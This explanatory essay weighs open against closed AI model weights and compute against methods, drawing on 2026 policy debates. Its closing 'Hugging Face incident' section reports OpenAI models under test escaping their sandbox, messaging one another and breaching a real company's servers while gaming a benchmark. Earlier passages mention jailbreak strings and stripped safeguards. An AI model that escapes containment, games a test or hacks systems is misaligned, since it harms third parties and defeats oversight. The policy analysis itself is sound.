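# Open and Closed AI Models, and Whether Computing Power or Better Methods Drive Progress

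## How models are released and what makes them capable

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as answering questions or writing software. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Two disputes about such models recur in AI policy. The first is whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download or keep them on their own servers and sell access. The second is whether capability comes mainly from more computing power or better methods.

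Both disputes concern a model's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and the weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections between those units. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Once training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

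Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). At a little over half a byte per weight, the model fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, even though developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

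### What the holder of the weights can do

A customer of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, but never receives the weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and pay only for hardware and electricity, or choose among hosting companies, as the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) points out. Running the model on their own machines also lets them keep confidential data in-house. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), study its internal workings, or share copies.

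Some closed services sell fine-tuning too, but the provider decides what to allow. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without that check, whether to teach it legal drafting or to remove its refusals. Some of a commercial model's protections are also outside the weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with other software, and systems of this kind often include filters that block harmful requests. Someone who downloads only the weights can run the model without those filters.

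A developer that runs a model as a service can watch for abuse, ban an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. Publishing weights is also permanent, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already saved.

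People who have a model's file may still be unable to use it. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separates availability from accessibility. An open-weight model is of little use to people without the chips, software or skills to run it, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach a mass public. On hardware, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

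### The range of release options

Ways of releasing a model range from fully closed to fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar list. The table below adapts both.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | Full control, sometimes including secrecy about the model's existence | Google's Flamingo |
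| Selected partners | Chosen organisations test or use the model | The choice of who gets in | The two largest versions of GPT-2 in May 2019 |
| Public service | Customers send requests through an app or from their own software | Weights, filters, usage records, the power to ban | Claude 4 |
| Service with fine-tuning | Customers also train their own version through the service | The same, plus a say over what customers train | GPT-5 |
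| Downloadable weights | Anyone can run, study and alter the model | The terms of the licence | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights with data and code | Anyone can also examine or repeat the training | Licence terms, if any | Olmo, from the research institute Ai2 |

The arrangement in the second row can break down. Solaiman treats limiting access to chosen users as a separate decision, which a developer can apply to a service or to a download. This works reasonably well for a service, because the developer can withdraw access, but for a download it depends on every recipient keeping the file private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

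### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) does so in its headline, then explains that for AI the term mostly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter test for AI in 2024. Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

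A developer does not have to publish all of a model's data for the model to count as open source. Where the law or privacy forbids sharing, as with medical records, a detailed description is enough. Some critics wanted full access to everything, but the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that requiring this would limit open-source AI to a niche of models that need only freely shareable data.

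Even with that allowance, few models qualify. When volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none of them shipped the data recipe that the definition requires. (Mozilla prints ten criteria next to this finding. They come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no clause about data; the data requirement is in the 2024 text.)

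A permissive licence does not close this gap, because it covers only what the developer chooses to release. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Initiative approves. Restrictive licences, meanwhile, are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

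The missing training data hardly matters to most businesses, because they can run and fine-tune the model without it. It matters a good deal to researchers, because some experiments can't be done with the weights alone. For example, one group used Olmo's full training set and saved copies from different stages of its training to observe how the model memorised or forgot new information they added to the data.

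### How release norms changed

OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its next model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news, impersonation and spam as reasons for releasing only a much smaller version. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. Over nine months it released four sizes in turn, from 117 million parameters to the full model. It later said it had published the largest weights because it had not seen significant misuse.

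GPT-3 followed in June 2020, but OpenAI offered it only as a service, not as a download. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few organisations could run such large models, and a service let the company respond to misuse after release. Much of the industry moved the same way. In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Safety was the stated reason for much of this, but Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recalls that some observers at the time noticed companies becoming secretive just as the models became commercially valuable.

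The turn back towards openness was partly an accident. On February 24, 2023 Meta announced Llama, with weights for approved researchers and officials only. A week later they were on the open internet. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, then published Llama 2 for anyone to download on July 18. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models of their own. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. (It had published the weights of other kinds of model in between, such as the speech recogniser Whisper.)

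The largest open-weight releases of 2026 came from China. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model up to then. When Moonshot launched K3, it said the best closed models were still ahead. Alibaba had also promised to release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. By late November, the largest open-weight model was Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

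### What makes a model capable

The first ingredient is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A rule of thumb gives it from two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the data forward through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

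Many recent models complicate N. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts": it contains 896 specialised blocks and sends each token through only 16 of them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters out of the 2.8 trillion, and the active ones are what count for compute. Suppose a developer trains a model of that shape on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that People's Daily Online gives for a Southeast Asian model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Then:

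C ≈ 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for K3. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters would have inflated the answer by a factor of 27.

Developers often do this calculation in reverse, starting with the computing power they have. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a South Korean government programme, with 512 Nvidia B200 chips available for about 70 days. The developers calculated the total compute this allowed and designed the model to fit. If we assume a round figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model with 33 billion active parameters, like this one, that is enough for roughly 16 trillion tokens of training. The same chips would need about 500 days for the K3-sized run above. Fitted formulas known as scaling laws help developers choose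 between a bigger model and more data.

The quality of training data matters as well as the amount. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages from links that had earned at least three "karma" points on the forum Reddit, which was an inexpensive way to use human judgment as a filter. Developers now also remove duplicates and harmful text, and balance topics and languages.

Then there are methods, meaning everything that gets a better model out of the same operations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* credits changes to the network's architecture, together with better training and data recipes, with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor Kimi K2. The company's statement, reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, explains the number: each unit of compute yields about 2.5 times as much intelligence as before, when model size and data are in the best proportion. (Xinhua turned this into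 an increase "by 250 percent", which would be 3.5 times.)

After training a model on broad data, developers begin post-training, in which they fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People can judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers, so developers can train the model on many problems without a human marking them.

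Finally, a model can use more compute while it answers. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, sometimes a great many, before they give a result. This helps most with hard problems in mathematics, science and software, but it raises the cost of every answer. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 gains had come increasingly from post-training and from this extra compute, although larger initial training runs continued to help. Two people with identical weights can get quite different performance if one has more chips to run the model on. The formula for C above does not include the compute used for answers.

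### Effective compute

To compare hardware with ideas one needs a common unit. Effective compute provides it:

E = A × C

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to some baseline. If Kimi K2's methods are the baseline, A is 1 for K2 and 2.5 for K3. A run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with K3's methods is then equivalent to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with K2's, so a developer that adopts the new methods can match its old results with 40% of the chips.

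Because E is the product of A and C, their yearly growth factors multiply. If A grows by a factor of *a* each year and C by a factor of *c*, then after *t* years E has grown by a factor of (*a* × *c*)ᵗ. To use invented numbers, if methods become three times as efficient each year and compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two, compared with 16-fold in two years from compute alone.

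If two companies use the same methods but one always has a quarter of the other's chips, it will also have a quarter of the effective compute, because effective compute is the product of chips and methods. This ratio stays the same however fast methods improve, but faster improvement does shorten the time the smaller company needs to reach the leader's present level. It is one year behind if effective compute grows fourfold a year, and a little under seven months behind if it grows twelvefold. To match the leader's effective compute, it needs methods four times as good, which means inventing something the leader lacks.

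The formula assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, but some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with the size of the training run. For those methods, A depends on C, so there is no single way to divide progress between the two.

### How the two disputes connect

If computing power determines how capable a model is, only the developers with the most chips can reach the frontier, and they also decide who else gets access. Publishing weights then lets others benefit from compute that the developer has already spent. A university that downloads K3 gets the result of a training run it could never have paid for, though it still needs chips to run the model. Keeping weights closed would be an effective way to limit access, because outsiders would lack the compute to train a comparable model themselves.

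If better methods drive progress, keeping a model closed is a weaker barrier to competitors. They can learn methods from papers and from staff who change jobs, and developers sometimes publish their own. Moonshot, for example, released a technical report and some of its training software along with K3's weights. Competitors can then build something similar, so withholding a model mostly delays them. OpenAI took roughly this view of GPT-2 in 2019.

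People who agree on whether compute or methods drive progress can still disagree about release. Someone who thinks compute matters most may want weights published, because otherwise a handful of companies will control the technology, or may want them kept closed, because withholding them would be effective. Someone who thinks methods matter most may consider secrecy futile, or may think a few months' delay is worth having if defenders use it well, and want developers to keep their methods secret too. All four positions are coherent, and choosing among them also requires judging whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger.

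## The case for releasing weights

On July 24, 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking US policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. The Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 a week earlier. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to limit Americans' access to Chinese open models. The letter never mentions China and makes a general case for open weights based on cost, competition, control and security.

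### Who signed, and what they sell

Nvidia, which sells AI chips, was an original signatory, as were Dell, which sells servers, and Microsoft and IBM, which rent out computing power. Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish model weights, and Hugging Face runs the main site for downloading them. Perplexity, Replit and ServiceNow sell products built on models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that sell such products. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla are open-source software non-profits.

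OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. Within a day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google joined over the weekend. Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 organisations had signed. Its copy of the letter shows that later signatories included Amazon, AMD, Intel, SpaceX and the research non-profit EleutherAI. Anthropic never signed, but it published a reply three days later. According to Willison's summary in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the company worries about misuse but says it has never advocated a ban.

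Most signatories make money when models are cheap. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo, calls this commoditising your complements in *Open Language Models* (2026). A complement is something people buy alongside your product, so if models cost nothing, customers have more to spend on chips and hosting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, "Free AI should be great for chips." OpenAI and Google fit this explanation less well, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to release anything.

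### Access, competition and control

The signatories first argue that releasing weights lets startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. This assumes that most work does not need the best model, and the signatories say organisations should save frontier capability for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised models elsewhere. That seems right for a clinic that wants to sort referral letters. The argument also assumes that some developers will keep paying to train new models and giving them away, though each could decide to stop.

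The argument from competition applies to cloud companies and chipmakers as well as developers. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it and at what price. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the same model, and a host can move it to another maker's chips if those are cheaper. Licences can limit this competition. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses above a $20 million revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement, so the hosts best placed to compete with Moonshot need its consent.

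The signatories argue that a company that downloads a model and runs it itself gains control over it and keeps any version it fine-tunes. If the company instead fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the tuned version stays on the developer's servers and may disappear when the developer retires the original. A company that downloads a model does, however, need the means to run it.

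### Scrutiny and security

The signatories write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." If the weights are public, researchers can test a model for as long as they like, without the developer's permission, and publish what they find. Some failures can be found without the weights. For example, any paying customer can discover that a model invents legal cases. Weights matter more when the problem is hard to see from ordinary answers, such as a hidden trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour, or when researchers want to know how easily someone could train the safeguards away. The Open Source Initiative cautions that even with the weights, people without the training data and code cannot fully inspect why a model gave a particular output.

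The signatories also warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". Huang told Axios that a world relying on one model would be much more vulnerable. This mixes two problems, outages and shared flaws. If a developer's servers go down, all its customers lose the service at once, and running the same model on many hosts fixes that. But a flaw in the weights is present in every copy, so if half of an industry downloads the same model, half of the industry has the same flaw. Fixing that requires a variety of models, which several competing closed developers could also provide.

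On security, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities". Hugging Face needed such models that month, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached its systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. Filters have trouble telling investigators from attackers because both may paste in the same malicious code.

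A closed provider could address this by vetting defenders and relaxing the filters for them. Huang himself asked Anthropic to offer its restricted cyber model, Claude Mythos, to everyone "as a service", which would not involve publishing weights. With published weights, a security team in an emergency needs nobody's approval and does not have to send confidential logs to another company. Attackers get the same freedom, and the letter does not contain enough evidence to show whether they gain more from it than defenders do.

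### Research that needs the weights

Lambert's main reason for building open models is basic science, which gets little attention in the letter. The clearest case is interpretability research, the attempt to work out how a model produces its answers. Researchers feed in a sentence, record the numbers that pass between the layers, and look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. Then they change those numbers to test whether the pattern affects the answer or is a coincidence. Both steps require access to the model's internal numbers, which an ordinary customer of a closed service doesn't have.

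Releasing weights also makes experiments repeatable. A company may update or retire the model behind its service, and other laboratories then can't rerun studies that used it. A laboratory that has saved the weights can keep using exactly the same model. Lambert's list of open models that researchers use includes Pythia, a family trained at different sizes so that people could study the effects of scale, and Meta's OPT, which came with a logbook of its training. Staff at closed developers can do similar work on their own models, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

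### When a supplier or government withdraws a model

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1.

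Nobody could have switched off downloaded copies in the same way. A government can forbid a developer from publishing its next model and punish companies for using an existing one, but a hospital in Lyon that has already downloaded that model can keep running it. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) described technological self-reliance as the obsession of that week's G7 summit and of VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris.

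Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took up the theme in an essay, "Build or surrender", on October 15. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) contrasts it with the more popular view in EU politics, that Europe should concentrate on using AI and leave the best models to others. According to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), Mensch starts his reply with the €260 billion a year that European companies already pay to American cloud and software firms. The internet at least ran on open protocols that nobody owned, but the owners of AI models can raise prices, restrict uses or withdraw a version.

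Awkwardly for Mensch, Huxiu also reports that one of Mistral's own customers had just replaced Mistral's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi, all Chinese open-weight models, running on European servers at half the cost. That customer can no longer be cut off, but it still depends on Chinese developers for the next version and its licence. Open weights therefore give a country a minimum level of capability that nobody can take away, but not the ability to build a successor, which is what Mensch wants Europe to have.

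### Dissidents and the concentration of power

Dependence on a company puts some users in more direct danger. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, makes their case in "Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom," published in the *Journal of Democracy*. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company that can read it, and a government can later demand the records. Paid services usually require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian rule cannot get. Running a model on the dissident's own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein describes activists who have used AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down.

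Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. A local model also offers no protection if the police seize the laptop. The police can download the same model too, but Gladstein argues that authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so leaving activists without it would only widen the gap between them.

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Tony Blair Institute, sees preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good as the clearest reason for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The danger is that a few companies control access to the best models, and that a government which controls those companies can decide for them. Publishing a model's weights ends that control for that model, but the companies keep their chips and whatever they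 train next.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) agreed that openness spreads control and allows outside oversight. But they concluded that for some highly capable models the risks might outweigh these benefits, and that developers should not release such models openly, "at least not initially."

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories rely heavily on the history of software. Open-source programs now support most of the internet, although many people in the 1980s believed that software would improve only if companies kept their code secret. The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to the organisations that use it. The signatories conclude in their letter that transparency can be "more secure than obscurity".

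Suppose a web server crashes when someone sends it an overlong password. Anyone can read the code, find the line that fails to check the length and write a correction. The maintainers review a few changed lines and publish a new version, which machines around the world install, often automatically.

Suppose a model gives useful instructions for breaking into a bank's network. The behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so there is no faulty line of code to find. A researcher can discover the problem by testing and can fine-tune the model to refuse, but nobody can read the new weights and confirm that the behaviour is gone or that nothing else has changed. The developer also cannot push the repaired version to people who already have the old one.

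Plenty of servers also run out-of-date software, so the last problem isn't unique to AI. The bigger difference is that a server's owner wants the flaw fixed because it exposes them to attack, while a criminal who has downloaded a model prefers the version that does not refuse. The think tank CFG, in a submission on European open digital ecosystems, notes that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already circulating, and warns against simply applying open-source policy arguments to advanced AI.

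Defenders of open weights reasonably reply that nobody can read a closed model's weights line by line either, including its developer, so the choice is between a model that thousands of people can examine and one that a few can. Outsiders who find a weakness can publish a test for it, a filter that blocks it or a retrained version. Banks and hospitals will adopt these because they want a reliable system. Users can also run a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what it can reach. Huang gives this answer to fears of hidden back doors in Chinese models.

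This reply works for flaws that hurt the person running the model, such as bad medical advice or a weakness to malicious web pages, and the comparison with software is fairly good there. It does not work when the person running the model is the threat. The comparison is also weaker on cost, because a volunteer with a laptop can add a useful feature to Linux, but someone has to pay for each new large model all at once.

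### Which arguments need frontier weights

Some advocates want the best models to be open. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be "permitted by default", with restrictions only where a risk is unacceptable and can't be addressed by less burdensome means. Several of the arguments above are for much more limited openness.

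An adequate model is enough for everyday business use, for keeping control over data, and as a backup if a bank loses its main AI service. Dissidents are limited by the laptops they own, so a better small model would help them more than a public copy of the largest one. Much interpretability work also runs on modest models, and repeatable experiments need a model that stays the same but not necessarily one of the best. These users would still want newer weights from time to time, but they could wait a year for them.

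Parity for defenders is different because it depends on what attackers have. If attackers can get frontier capability by stealing weights or tricking a closed service, last year's open model may not be enough to stop them. The letter says most organisations rarely need the frontier, which is in some tension with its claim that defenders need to match their attackers. Scrutiny is similar, since tests on an old model may miss dangers that appear only in a more capable one. However, a developer can let chosen outside researchers examine a new model's weights without publishing them.

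Competition falls in between, because an open model puts pressure on a closed model's price only for tasks that both do about equally well. Seger's concern about power depends most on the size of the gap between open and closed models. If open models are a few months behind, no company has exclusive control of an important capability for long. If they are several years behind, or if the leaders keep their strongest models for internal use, publishing older weights does little to limit the leaders' power.

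## The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

The case for closed weights concerns the few most capable models, where a mistake could do serious damage and the developer could not take the model back. Hardly anyone wants developers to keep every model closed. In a July 27, 2026 post replying to the July open letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

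### Release cannot be undone

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to a reporter quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI could do this only because it had not published the weights.

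Monitoring, account bans and later fixes depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. So do limits on how heavily someone uses a model, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Some safeguards are very easy to remove. Seger and her co-authors noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code.

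Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Seger and her co-authors describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

Open models are also harder to test. A developer can test a closed model in roughly the form its customers will use, including the filters. Before publishing weights, it has to consider what other people could turn the model into by fine-tuning it, and a good result on the original is little evidence of how the altered versions will behave.

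If a developer holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, it can publish the weights six months later, and users have lost six months. If it publishes a model that turns out to be dangerous, it cannot undo the mistake. Waiting is therefore justified when the possible harm is large and a few months of testing could reveal it. For a weak model, even the worst outcome is minor, so delaying release is a waste.

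Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who blogs as antirez, argues that slowing AI down also causes deaths, because it delays medical discoveries. This is a stronger objection to pausing development than to keeping weights closed, since medical researchers can still use a closed model through its developer's service for any work that doesn't require the weights themselves.

### The argument in 2023

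Seger and her co-authors set out most of this case when the leading models were GPT-4 and Claude 2. They thought those models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, and aimed their advice at the next generation of models. They expected attackers to benefit more than defenders as models improved, partly because finding and fixing a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money.

They also proposed ways to get some of the benefits of openness without a public download. A developer could release a model in stages, give approved researchers an interface for studying its internal workings, or send the weights to vetted recipients with a unique fingerprint in each copy. They expected that some models would become safe to publish once society had better defences.

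Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he once objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then become a frontier developer. In practice most people lack the computing power for that, which Alexander finds less frightening. His old worry applies more if computing power matters less.

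### What Amodei asked for

After critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated one. He described two dangers, and the first has little to do with published weights.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. The most dangerous such model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He wrote that open weights may add to this second danger, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

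He proposed three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China cannot build better models than the US without American chips.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Training on another model's outputs takes much less compute than starting from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly get around the chip controls.
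- **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei says this would have to be global, with China taking part.

He agreed with the July letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and acknowledged that new training methods might make open models safer. Sanfilippo, for example, suggests leaving the dangerous branches of science out of the training data.

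### A ban, a test and a business decision

People in this debate mix up three positions, and Kimi K3 helps show how they differ. Under a ban on Chinese open weights, American companies could not use K3 even if it passed every safety test. Under a testing rule, Moonshot could publish K3 if the results were good enough, and a closed American model would face the same tests. A company that keeps its own weights closed for commercial reasons is making no claim about K3. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter while continuing to sell closed models.

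A testing rule can still act as a ban on the open release of a particular model. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests that a government agency could act if a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. A model might pass when its developer keeps it closed, filters requests and watches for abuse, but fail as a download because users could remove those protections. Mowshowitz argues that this is unavoidable because a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government finds.

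How much this matters depends on which models count as dangerous. Alexander called Amodei's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, an exemption for models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" will not cover the best open models. Amodei can truthfully say he does not want to ban open weights as a category, but his policy could still keep the strongest ones off the internet.

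### Does the argument just protect Anthropic's business?

Anthropic has released no open-weight models, so it stands to gain from restrictions on them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting established companies from competitors.

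A financial motive does not make the point about irreversibility false, and many of the letter's signatories have one too, because they make money from open models. Looking at each proposal separately is more useful. Opposing a ban on Chinese models goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, as Amodei pointed out. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its competitors. Testing would cost Anthropic money, but it can afford this more easily than most.

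Mike Masnick (Techdirt, 2026) objects most to the distillation proposal. He argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Amodei would answer that release tests do nothing about a secret military model, which is his main fear. That reply is fair, but it makes the distillation proposal part of a strategy for staying ahead of China, so the case for closed weights needs other support.

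### Testing and small developers

Masnick also expects mandatory testing to turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage. Anthropic's framework is meant to prevent this by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university would be exempt. So would the South Korean developers of A.X K2 if that were their largest model, since its training run falls well below the compute threshold.

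These thresholds address the objection about cost but weaken the safety case, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger one, would be exempt from the rules and could publish the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. Such a threshold would cover that company, but it would also bring back the burden on small developers. Mishcon de Reya thinks it is right to exempt small developers but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

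### The Hugging Face incident

The July break-in is evidence against equating "closed" with "safe". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and had tried to cut them off from the internet. Many of the 898 problems were extremely hard, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

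The models kept trying anyway. They found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched outside services for solutions. This led them to Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of them already had the right answers by then, but they wrongly inferred that the scoring system required more.

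Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not stop the tests. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Sanfilippo expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading company, while its staff are testing something new. He also thinks leaks are a greater risk than planned releases, because one employee could leave with a few terabytes of weights that nobody has finished testing. Amodei's testing proposal would help little here, since this accident happened during testing and the model mainly responsible was never meant for public release. Anthropic's framework goes further, with security requirements and risk reports that cover models used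 only inside a company.

Keeping weights closed lets a company control a model, but someone still has to make sure that it does. After the incident, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had these protections but did not use them on this test.

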